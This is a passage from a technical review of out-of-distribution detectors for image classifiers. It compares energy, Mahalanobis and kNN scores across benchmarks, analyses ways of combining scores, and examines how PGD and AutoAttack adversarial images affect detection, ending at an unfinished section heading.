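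This explanation is plausible, but it rests on eight combinations of network and dataset. By Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own measure, features were about as tightly clustered on CIFAR-100 (a spread of 0.0079) as on CIFAR-10 (0.0081). This does not fit their claim that loose clustering partly caused CTM's weaker results on CIFAR-100. The poorer alignment of weights and means on CIFAR-100 (0.128, against 0.032 on CIFAR-10) is a more plausible cause. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the transformer's architecture from that of its pretraining, because VGG-13 was not pretrained.

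### Energy, Mahalanobis and kNN on the same benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 compares the basic detectors directly. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
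| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| kNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

kNN did best of the four on CIFAR-10, for both near and far images. On the two larger problems, it beat the energy on far-OOD images and lost to it on near-OOD ones, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results for VGG-13 would suggest. Relative Mahalanobis showed the opposite pattern, with a slight lead over the energy on near-OOD images and a deficit of about three points on far-OOD ones. This matches the trade-off already seen on ConvNeXtV2-B.

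Adding activation shaping (ASH) to the energy score changes the ranking again. On ImageNet, ASH had AUROCs of 78.2% on the near set and 95.7% on the far set, better than all four detectors in the table. On CIFAR-10, its AUROCs were 75.3% and 78.5%, worse than all four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best across the benchmarks.

The number of classes appears to affect the original Mahalanobis distance more than the energy score or kNN. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, which use the same far-OOD sets and the same type of network, Mahalanobis's AUROC fell by 20 points (89.7% to 69.4%) when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100. The energy score and kNN each fell by about 11 points. A single covariance matrix may fit 100 classes less well than 10. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, and its classifier was only 77% accurate, compared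 with 95% for CIFAR-10, so these differences could also have contributed to the drop.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found another effect of class count when they tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random features switched off and averages the results. It improved the best score in all nine tests on TinyImageNet but worsened it, usually by a small margin, in eight of nine on CIFAR-10.

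Ordinary shifts are a problem for nearly all these detectors if the goal is to let known classes through. Zhang and colleagues supplemented the ordinary ImageNet images with corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. For the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, because the detector often flagged shifted images of known classes as novel.

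Some of those false alarms would be useful. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the original images and 54.4% once the altered ones were included, so it had probably misclassified many of the flagged images. A system that should keep working in bad weather needs a detector that tolerates such changes. If a person can review every flagged image, a detector that is sensitive to these changes may be better.

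### Architecture, training recipe and pretraining

On OpenOOD v1.5, two transformers classified ImageNet about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50 but were not clearly better at detecting novel images. The best detector did change, because Relative Mahalanobis worked much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, while ReAct and ASH worked much worse.

The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of individual classes departs from the shared covariance that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. It was 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization, and 0.24 for DeiT3, which has essentially the same architecture but was trained differently. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, which has a different transformer architecture.

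These departures affect detection. With the original Mahalanobis distance, the first network accepted 31.3% of NINCO images and SwinV2-B accepted 58.2%, even though SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). An engineer can check for this problem using ordinary data alone, by measuring how much feature lengths and class variances differ. Large differences are a reason to normalize the features before using the distance.

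In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of pretraining by treating six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as novel. They left three pretrained encoders unchanged and trained only a new head on each. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Encoder | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 64.6% | 48.1% | 52.6% |
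| ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network | 70.6% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.0% |

With the two convolutional encoders, the Mahalanobis and kNN distances were close to chance, and the energy score was clearly better. With CLIP, all three detectors did much better, and the energy score was no longer ahead. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, but at one useful threshold, where each detector flagged 95% of the novel images, Mahalanobis also flagged 51.8% of the ordinary ones, while the energy score and kNN flagged about 38%.

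The result for convolutional encoders is the reverse of OpenOOD's result for CIFAR-10, where kNN beat the energy score. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained the whole OpenOOD network on CIFAR-10, so its features were organised around the known classes. Bhatti and colleagues trained only the head, so only the energy score benefited from training on those classes.

CLIP also has a different architecture from the other two encoders, so this test alone cannot establish that pretraining caused the improvement. OpenOOD v1.5 compares two vision transformers of the same size and design. DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, did better on every detection test than the other, which was trained on labelled ImageNet images.

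### Medical images

The energy does far worse on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* covers 24 post-hoc detectors on three tasks: identifying dividing cells in tissue slides, naming surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations, and telling healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. These are the AUROCs on near-OOD images:

| Detector | Tissue | Instruments | Brain scans |
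|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| kNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |

The benchmark also has far-OOD images and ordinary shifts for each task, making nine settings. Mahalanobis and kNN beat the energy score in all nine, and relative Mahalanobis beat it in six. On brain scans from a different scanner or with a different MRI setting, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 96.3% and the energy score had 33.9%.

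Two of the energy score's near-OOD AUROCs are below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The instrument classifier shows how this happens. Its average confidence was 79.1% on ordinary images that it labelled "grasper", but 94.0% on images from robotic surgery on pigs that it gave the same label. The features of these novel images also lay mostly near the grasper class.

*OpenMIBOOD* suggests that feature-space detectors work better on medical images because these images vary less than ordinary photographs and medical classifiers have fewer classes, which may produce tidier feature clusters. Having few classes also limits the energy score directly, because the logits depend on at most one feature direction per class.

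Feature-based detectors were still unreliable on some tasks. On far-OOD images for the instrument classifier, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 51.5% and kNN 37.8%.

A version of Mahalanobis that combines several layers had the highest average near-OOD AUROC, 96.1%, but that figure is misleading because *OpenMIBOOD* used novel examples to fit the layer weights and the detector mostly detected changes in equipment. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the scanner, laboratory and species had all changed, but did much worse when only the type of cell differed. On OpenOOD's near-OOD images for ImageNet, where such cues are weaker, it scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing.

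### Does training for tighter classes help?

CenterLoss trains a network to form more compact classes by penalising features that lie far from their class's centre. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that it makes detection worse, even though distance-based detectors can benefit from compact classes. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 93.7% with CenterLoss and 94.8% without it, although classification accuracy was slightly higher with it. Ray suggests that tight clusters make inputs that fall between classes harder to notice.

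The evidence for this is weak because the comparison used only one training run of each version. When Ray trained the CenterLoss version five times, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as the reported effect.

Ray's detector uses a small network, trained on house-number images and random noise, to combine the Mahalanobis distance with a cosine similarity and the softmax entropy. Its large lead over the plain Mahalanobis distance, which scored 67.9%, is weak evidence of CenterLoss's effect because the two detectors also ran on different classifiers. The classifier in Ray's system was 93.1% accurate, compared with 87.1% for the plain detector's classifier.

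OpenOOD v1.5 includes a related method, CIDER, which trains features to form well-separated groups on a sphere and then applies kNN. In far-OOD detection, CIDER scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.0% for kNN on a conventionally trained network. On CIFAR-100, CIDER scored 80.5%, compared with 82.4% for kNN on the conventional network. Better-separated classes can therefore help or hurt, and Ray's result isn't strong enough to justify a general rule against compact features.

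### Choosing a detector by setting

| Conditions | Detector favoured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with many classes, near-OOD images | Energy or maximum logit, with relative Mahalanobis about equal | Moderate. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier and Zhang and colleagues broadly agree, but the margins are small |
| Convolutional network, far-OOD images | kNN, or a hybrid such as NNGuide | Moderate. kNN led the energy by about 1 to 3 points on OpenOOD |
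| Convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, near-OOD images | Unclear: kNN on OpenOOD, energy on VGG-13 | Mixed. The networks, measures and sets of detectors differed |
| ImageNet network with widely varying feature lengths | Mahalanobis with normalized features | Strong. Müller and Hein tested 44 networks |
| Pretrained transformer fine-tuned on a small dataset | GradNorm or kernel PCA error | Weak to moderate. One careful study of one type of transformer |
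| Frozen CLIP encoder | No clear winner by AUROC | Weak. Bhatti and colleagues tested one split of CIFAR-10 |
| Medical images with few classes | Mahalanobis or kNN | Moderate. Both led the energy in all nine settings, but were sometimes near or below chance |
| Altered images of known classes that should pass as ordinary | None of the standard detectors | Moderate. Most lost over 10 points on one large benchmark |
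| Network trained with CenterLoss | Unknown | Weak. Ray compared single training runs |

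## How are scores combined, and when does combining make things worse?

No detector is best on every kind of novelty, so an engineer may want to run two and combine their scores. Adding the raw scores rarely makes sense. In the example with 512 features, the energies of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of about 1, while their squared distances have a standard deviation of about 32, so a raw sum would rank inputs almost entirely by distance.

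### Putting scores on one scale

The simplest remedy is to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on ordinary data.

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combine and Conquer* that z-scores correct for the mean and spread of a distribution but not for its shape. If one detector's scores have a long tail, ordinary inputs may occasionally get a z-score of 6 on that detector but almost never on another. Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest ordinary score to 0 and the highest to 1, has the same problem, and a single calibration image with an extreme score can change the whole scale.

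Empirical p-values do correct for shape. An input's p-value is the share of ordinary inputs whose score is at least as extreme. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the version

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration inputs scoring at least as high}\}}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of ordinary inputs set aside for calibration. If 9 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.01. A new ordinary input is equally likely to land at any rank among the others, so its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) shows for continuous scores. About 5% of ordinary inputs therefore get a p-value below 0.05, whatever the detector. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*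 (2022) adds that p-values also help when some scores are high for novel inputs and others are low, since one can count from whichever end signals novelty.

Ranks can't distinguish between inputs that score beyond the calibration data. With 999 calibration inputs, any input above the highest ordinary score gets a p-value of 0.001, however far above it is. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) fits a smooth curve to the ordinary scores and computes the p-value from that. This distinguishes the far inputs again, but their p-values then depend on how accurate the curve is where there is no data.

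### When averaging hurts

Averaging the z-scores gives every detector equal weight, even if some are more informative than others. To see the effect, suppose that two scores are Gaussian with variance 1 on both ordinary and novel inputs. Novel inputs score higher on average by $d_1$ on the first and $d_2$ on the second, with $d_1 \ge d_2$, and the scores have correlation $r$ within each group. A score whose means differ by $d$ between the two groups has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

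The average moves by $(d_1 + d_2)/2$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, so its separation is

$$d_{\text{avg}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}.$$

This is larger than $d_1$ only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+r)} - 1.$$

Averaging two uncorrelated scores beats using the stronger one alone only if the weaker one has at least 41% of the stronger one's separation. This threshold rises to 73% at $r = 0.5$ and 90% at $r = 0.8$, because less noise cancels in the average when the scores are more correlated on ordinary inputs. On the five networks in *CORE*, the correlation between the energy and the cosine score ranged from 0.06 to 0.49, which would put the threshold between 46% and 73%.

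If a score has a separation of $d = 2$, adding an independent, uninformative score reduces the separation to 1.41 and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.84. Adding nine such scores instead of one reduces the AUROC to 0.67. In the 512-feature example, lowering the top logit moved the energy by four standard deviations and the distance by only half a standard deviation, so averaging the two would do worse than using the energy alone.

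Better weights would avoid the loss. For independent scores, the best weights are proportional to the separations, so a useless score gets a weight of zero. For correlated scores, the best weight can be negative. Suppose the second score carries no information about novelty on its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Averaging the two lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.77. Subtracting 0.8 times the second score from the first raises it to 0.99, because this removes variation that the two share. The Relative Mahalanobis distance uses the same effect by subtracting a background distance.

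These weights depend on the separations $d_1$ and $d_2$, which vary with the novelty. An engineer can measure the correlation on ordinary data, but not the separations, so weights that suit one novelty may be wrong for the next.

### ViM adds a feature residual to the energy

ViM, or virtual-logit matching, is the method that Wang and colleagues built from the energy and the residual (how far the features extend outside the main directions of the training data). It works in three steps:

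1. Compute the residual length $\rho$ of the input.
2. Multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual.
3. Add $\alpha\rho$ to the list of logits, as if it belonged to an extra class called "novel", and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score.

In symbols,

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\rho}}{e^{\alpha\rho} + \sum_k e^{f_k}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha\rho + E)}}.$$

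The probability rises whenever $\alpha\rho + E$ rises, so ViM ranks inputs exactly as a weighted sum of the residual and the energy would. Suppose training images have an average top logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, which makes $\alpha = 2$. An input with an energy of −10 then gets a probability of 0.5 if its residual is 5, and 0.998 if its residual is 8.

$\alpha$ matches the averages of the two signals but not their spreads, so the signal that varies more has more influence on the ranking. Wang and colleagues tried multiplying $\alpha$ by various factors and found that leaving it unchanged worked best overall, although other values worked better on some test sets.

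With equal weights and no correlation assumed, the averaging formula predicts ViM's results surprisingly well. The table gives AUROCs for BiT, the large ResNet on which Wang and colleagues compared the two signals. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that people checked individually for new classes.

| Novel images | Energy | Residual | Predicted average | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.8% | 80.6% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
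| Textures | 81.1% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| iNaturalist | 84.5% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |

ViM beat both of its parts on all four sets. On ImageNet-O, where the energy is weak, the formula predicts a small loss, but ViM gained 2.3 points. Its unequal weights may explain the difference, or the two signals may be less Gaussian or less independent than the formula assumes. A combination that beats its parts can still lose to another detector. On iNaturalist, ViM lost to a score that reached 93.0% by comparing the softmax probabilities with the typical pattern for each class.

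### Multiplying scores

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define NNGuide's product of energy and similarity as

$$S(x) = -E(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[-E(x_i)\big]\cos(z, z_i),$$

where a higher value means a more ordinary input. The $x_i$ are stored training images with features $z_i$. The sum runs over the $k$ images for which the bracketed energy times the cosine is largest, so the method prefers neighbours that the classifier recognises confidently. Park and colleagues stored 1% of the training set and used $k = 10$.

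Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain why this can help when several classes have similar features. The energy adds up the evidence for all classes, so ten related classes with logits of 8 give a negative energy of $8 + \ln 10 = 10.3$, the same as one clear class with a logit of 10.3. An input that lies in the gap between related classes can therefore have the same energy as an in-distribution input. If its cosine with the nearest training images is 0.7, while a typical in-distribution input has a cosine near 1, multiplying the negative energy by the cosine gives a score about 30% lower, which can reveal that the input is out-of-distribution.

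A product is low if either factor is low, and multiplying one factor by a constant does not change the ranking, so the factors do not need a common scale. They must be positive, though, since two negative factors would multiply to a positive score. The negative energy is positive whenever the largest logit is at least zero. Adding a constant to a factor can change the ranking. For example, adding 100 to every logit would leave the classifier's predictions the same, but the energies would differ so little in relative terms that NNGuide would rank inputs almost entirely by similarity.

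Kirchheim and Ortmeier also multiply two scores: a detector's p-value and a score for how well the input satisfies weighted logical rules, such as that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. The rule score is minus the total weight of the rules that hold, and a higher product indicates novelty. If the weights sum to 6 and a blue stop sign breaks a rule with a weight of 4, its rule score rises from −6 to −2. With a p-value of 0.5, the product rises from −3 to −1. A very small p-value also brings the product close to its maximum of zero, so either score can flag the input. This again depends on the signs, and would fail if negative weights made the rule score positive.

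Park and colleagues compared several ways of combining energy and kNN scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaging over five sets of novel images. Energy alone had an AUROC of 90.8% and kNN alone 90.2%. Multiplying the two scores gave 92.2%, adding them gave 92.3%, and NNGuide gave 92.9%. Taking the maximum gave exactly the same result as kNN, and taking the minimum the same as energy, probably because the kNN score was larger than the energy score on nearly every image.

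NNGuide did worse than kNN alone on Textures, which can't be seen from the average. Its AUROC there was 91.5%, compared with 94.1% for kNN and 88.9% for energy. On MobileNet, a smaller network, NNGuide again did worse than kNN on Textures (89.3% against 90.9%), but its average over the five sets was 81.3%, well above the 75.2% for kNN alone and 68.9% for energy alone.

### Flagging an input if either score is extreme

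An engineer can also set a separate threshold for each score and flag an input when any score crosses its threshold. With p-values, this means flagging inputs whose smallest p-value is below a cutoff, a rule Tippett proposed in 1931. The rule suits cases where one detector responds strongly to a novel input and the others do not respond.

The price is extra false alarms. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary inputs together flag

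$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

If 11 independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of in-distribution inputs, 43% of those inputs will be flagged by at least one detector. With two independent detectors, halving each one's rate to 2.5% brings the combined rate to 4.94%. The combined rate cannot exceed 5% even if the detectors are correlated, because the chance that at least one flags an input is never more than the sum of their separate chances. In general, dividing the allowed rate by the number of detectors always keeps the total within the limit, but it makes the thresholds stricter than necessary when the detectors mostly flag the same inputs.

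Stricter thresholds also reduce detection. The table shows the share of novel inputs caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or just under 5% in the last column. It uses the same Gaussian model as before, where the scores are independent and the first has a separation of 2.

| Separation of the second score | First score alone | Average | Either score, at 2.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 88% | 77% |
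| 1 | 64% | 68% | 60% |
| 0 | 64% | 41% | 53% |
| −2 | 64% | 5% | 52% |

The average does better than the either-score rule when both scores contain evidence, but worse when only one does. In the last row, the second score moves in the wrong direction and cancels the first, so the average catches no more novel inputs than random flagging. Magesh and colleagues use a version of this case, with separations of 1 and −1, to argue against adding scores without knowing how they behave, though they acknowledge that the sum does better when both separations are 1. A score can realistically move in the wrong direction, since energy had AUROCs below 50% on some of *OpenMIBOOD*'s medical images.

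### Adding up moderate evidence

Fisher's method is a compromise between averaging the p-values and taking the smallest. It sums their logarithms and multiplies by −2, giving $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$, so one very small p-value can dominate, but several moderately small ones also raise the total. If two scores are independent and the product of their p-values is $q$, an in-distribution input has probability $q(1 - \ln q)$ of producing a result at least as extreme.

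If an input's two p-values are both 0.05, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.017, while Tippett's smallest-p rule gives 0.0975. If a second input's p-values are 0.001 and 0.6, Fisher's method gives 0.005 and Tippett's gives 0.002. The first input therefore looks more suspicious under Fisher's method than under Tippett's, and the reverse is true of the second.

The formula counts the same evidence twice if the scores are correlated. With two identical detectors, a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary inputs would flag 9.3%. Dadalto and colleagues use Brown's correction, which stretches the expected distribution according to how much the combined score varies on ordinary data. For two identical detectors, this brings the rate back to exactly 5%. The correction does not change how inputs are ranked, so it does not affect AUROC. An engineer can instead set the threshold directly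 on the combined scores of held-out ordinary inputs, which already reflect any correlation.

Magesh and colleagues developed a rule that controls false alarms under any correlation. It sorts the $K$ p-values and flags the input if, for any $i$, the $i$-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha i}{K(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the allowed false-alarm rate, and $\epsilon$ is a margin for the finite size of the calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, the guarantee holds with high probability for that particular set, not just on average over possible sets. The guarantee makes the rule strict. With 11 scores, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\epsilon = 1$, one score can flag an input by itself only if its p-value is below 0.0015.

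They tested the rule on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The scores were the energy, Mahalanobis distances from several layers, and Gram scores, which check whether pairs of features are active together as much as usual. On a ResNet-34, the energy alone caught 73% to 81% of novel images across four test sets, and the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis distance alone caught 83% to 91%. All 11 scores together caught 97% to 98%.

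Much of the gain over that single distance came from using more layers. On another network, DenseNet, the penultimate-layer distance detected 82.8% of novel images taken from ImageNet. Combining distances from four layers raised this to 95.2%, and adding the energy raised it to 98.1%. Adding the Gram scores as well lowered it to 97.2% and also lowered detection on two of the other three test sets.

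### Comparing the rules on the same detectors

Dadalto and colleagues applied these rules to 14 detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of novel images.

| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 89.8% |
| Average of z-scores | 89.3% |
| Average of p-values | 89.3% |
| Average after min-max scaling | 89.1% |
| Smallest p-value | 88.5% |
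| Best single detector | 88.4% |
| Largest p-value | 86.5% |

The choice of scale made little difference here when scores were averaged, and Fisher's method gained only half a point over plain averaging. Taking the largest p-value did worst, which makes sense because it requires every detector to score the input as unusual. The pool included a Mahalanobis detector with an average AUROC of 69.6%, so a weak detector need not ruin a large combination if most of the others are informative.

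Combinations do well when results are averaged over test sets, because the best single detector on one set may do badly on another. But on four of the eight sets, a single detector beat Fisher's method. Taking the smallest p-value worked better than Fisher's method on Textures (97.2% against 96.4%), where a few detectors were far ahead of the rest. On NINCO, where the detectors performed more similarly, it did worse than both Fisher's method (80.9% against 84.3%) and the best single detector.

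### Joint densities and gates

Another option is to model how the scores vary together on ordinary inputs, and flag combinations that have a low density. If the joint distribution of two z-scores is Gaussian, this amounts to a Mahalanobis distance with scores in place of features:

$$\frac{z_1^2 - 2r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - r^2}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, an input with z-scores of 2 and 2 gets a distance of 4.4, while an input with 2 and −2 gets 40. The second pair averages to zero, so averaging would miss it. But an input with −2 and −2 also gets 4.4, even though both detectors rate it as more typical than average. Some of a joint density's false alarms are therefore among the most typical inputs. A joint density also needs more calibration data as the number of scores grows.

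A gate instead chooses the weights separately for each input, as in *TriScore*, whose gate favours whichever score is furthest above its usual range.

### A test of the smallest-p rule

In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) tested the smallest-p rule on three pretrained encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50). For each encoder, Bhuyan trained two diffusion models to estimate how probable a feature vector is among ordinary images, one on raw features and the other on features scaled to equal variance. The scores came from these models and were neither energies nor Mahalanobis distances.

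The method turns each of the six estimates into a p-value and takes the smaller of the two for each encoder. The smaller of two p-values is no longer evenly spread between 0 and 1 (its average would be one third if the two were independent), so Bhuyan converts it to a new p-value by ranking it among that encoder's minimums for ordinary images. The final score is the smallest of the three new p-values. Its threshold is the value below which the scores of 5% of held-out ordinary images fall.

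The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. For each encoder it shows one of the two density models.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Combined without CLIP | 0.829 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
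| Combined without DINOv2 | 0.958 | 0.830 | 0.972 |
| Combined without ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.834 |

Unlike each individual encoder, the combination had no bad result on these sets. But it was about two points worse than the best encoder on each set, which contradicts the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms every individual encoder. Removing an encoder worsened the result by 11 to 13 points on the set where that encoder was strongest, and slightly improved the other results or left them unchanged.

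Simple kNN on DINOv2's features beat the combination on house numbers (0.978) and CIFAR-100 (0.976), but scored only 0.867 on corrupted images. A single density model of all three encoders' joined features, with 2.3 times as many parameters, scored 0.927, 0.895 and 0.973 on these tests, respectively.

The loss was larger with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data. CLIP alone had an AUROC of 0.903 on house numbers, and the combination had 0.806. Bhuyan attributes this to DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 scoring house numbers as probable. But the harm comes from ordinary images, which now have three chances to get a small p-value. Large p-values for house numbers would not hurt on their own, because the smallest-p rule ignores a large p-value when another is small. In the Gaussian model, adding two independent, uninformative detectors would by itself lower an AUROC of 0.903 to about 0.83.

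Bhuyan also proves that, at any cutoff, the combination catches at least as many novel inputs as its best member. But the combination can also raise more false alarms at that cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.05, each of three independent encoders flags 5% of ordinary images, but together they flag 14.3%. Lowering the combined rate to 5% requires a cutoff of 0.017. The proof therefore guarantees only that the combination, at a 5% false-alarm rate, catches at least as many novel inputs as its best member does at 1.7%.

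These calculations assume that the encoders are independent. Bhuyan found rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39 between them on ordinary images, so the formula is approximate. The threshold comes from the combined scores of held-out images, so it does not depend on the formula.

The assumption that ordinary p-values are evenly spread matters more in practice. It requires calibration images that the density models did not train on and that resemble the ordinary images in deployment. If conditions change, the most sensitive encoder can raise the false-alarm rate by itself. When Bhuyan blurred ordinary images slightly and added noise, the average log-likelihood fell by 4,171 under the ResNet-50 model in the table and by 93 under the DINOv2 model. That sensitivity is why the combination detects corrupted images so well. In a system that should accept slightly blurred photographs of known classes,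 it would cause false alarms that the other two encoders could not prevent.

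## Which attacks does each signal miss, and do combinations catch them?

An adversarial attack on a classifier can also change a detector's score, even if the attacker has never heard of the detector.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, shows how this happens. It changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. The loss is the cross-entropy from training, which contains the energy:

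$$-\log p_y = -f_y + \log\sum_k e^{f_k} = -f_y - E.$$

PGD can therefore raise the loss by lowering the correct logit, $f_y$, or by lowering the energy, which makes the input look more familiar.

The real cat photograph in the earlier example had logits of 11 for cat and 6 for dog, and an energy of −11.0. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes might leave logits of 8.4 for cat and 8.5 for dog, which raises the energy to −9.1 and makes the image look more novel. If the attack continues until the logits are 2 and 16, the energy falls to −16.0, and the image looks more familiar than the original. A feature-based distance has a better chance of catching this second image, because features that produce such an extreme logit probably lie far from those of ordinary dogs.

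### Five kinds of shift

*Expecting The Unexpected* introduces BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets that covers new classes, attacks, synthetic images, corrupted images and photographs showing several ImageNet classes. The paper compares 17 detectors on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for the transformer. The all-layer Mahalanobis score averages the distances at every layer with equal weight.

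| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 95.5% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 83.8% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

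The all-layer distance was the best of the 17 detectors on attacks, at 85.6%, and the worst on images with several labels, where its 26.1% was much worse than guessing. Reversing the score would raise the 26.1% to 73.9% but lower the 85.6% to 14.4%.

The multi-label images are 2,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each shows at least two of 17 object types that are also ImageNet classes, such as a banana next to a cup, and both objects take up a good part of the picture. A control set of COCO photographs with only one of these object types gave AUROCs of 46.7% for the all-layer distance and 56.7% for the energy. The low score of 26.1% therefore comes mostly from the extra objects, not from differences between COCO and ImageNet. An image with two familiar objects makes the label uncertain, which affects the logits, but it need not contain any unusual features.

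The averages for synthetic images also combine very different results. On the ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 73.1% on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, but only 42.4% on pictures from BigGAN, an older generator trained on ImageNet itself. Twelve of the 17 detectors rated BigGAN's pictures as more ordinary than real photographs. The classifier also labelled 88.6% of BigGAN's pictures correctly, compared with 74.2% of real ones.

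### Which attacks the energy misses

BROAD uses two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks, and for each image the benchmark keeps the result that fools the classifier most confidently. Both PGD and AutoAttack can change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark computes each attack once on the ResNet-50 and once on the transformer, then tests both networks on all the results. In the table, "other network" marks attacks computed on the network not being tested. The Mahalanobis columns use the last layer.

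| Attack | Transformer, energy | Transformer, Mahalanobis | Transformer, ensemble | ResNet-50, energy | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | ResNet-50, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, same network | 25.2% | 78.5% | 73.7% | 18.5% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| AutoAttack, same network | 73.5% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 84.5% | 74.4% | 82.9% |
| PGD, other network | 63.7% | 68.6% | 75.5% | 59.4% | 46.8% | 55.3% |
| AutoAttack, other network | 76.5% | 76.3% | 92.2% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 73.5% |

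The energy is far below chance only for PGD on the same network, as the formula for the loss predicts. AutoAttack includes attacks with other objectives, which may be why the energy does better there. On the ResNet-50, the energy beats the last-layer Mahalanobis distance on three of the four attacks, but the distance does so much better on the fourth that its average is higher, 68.9% against 59.6%.

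PGD images computed on the other network are hard to detect partly because they do little harm, reducing the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 74.2% to about 68%. But even among the images that did fool the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 46.3%, compared with 63.7% for the energy score and 71.9% for the maximum softmax probability. Mahalanobis can therefore miss attacks computed on another network even when it detects attacks computed on its own.

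### What the ensemble gains

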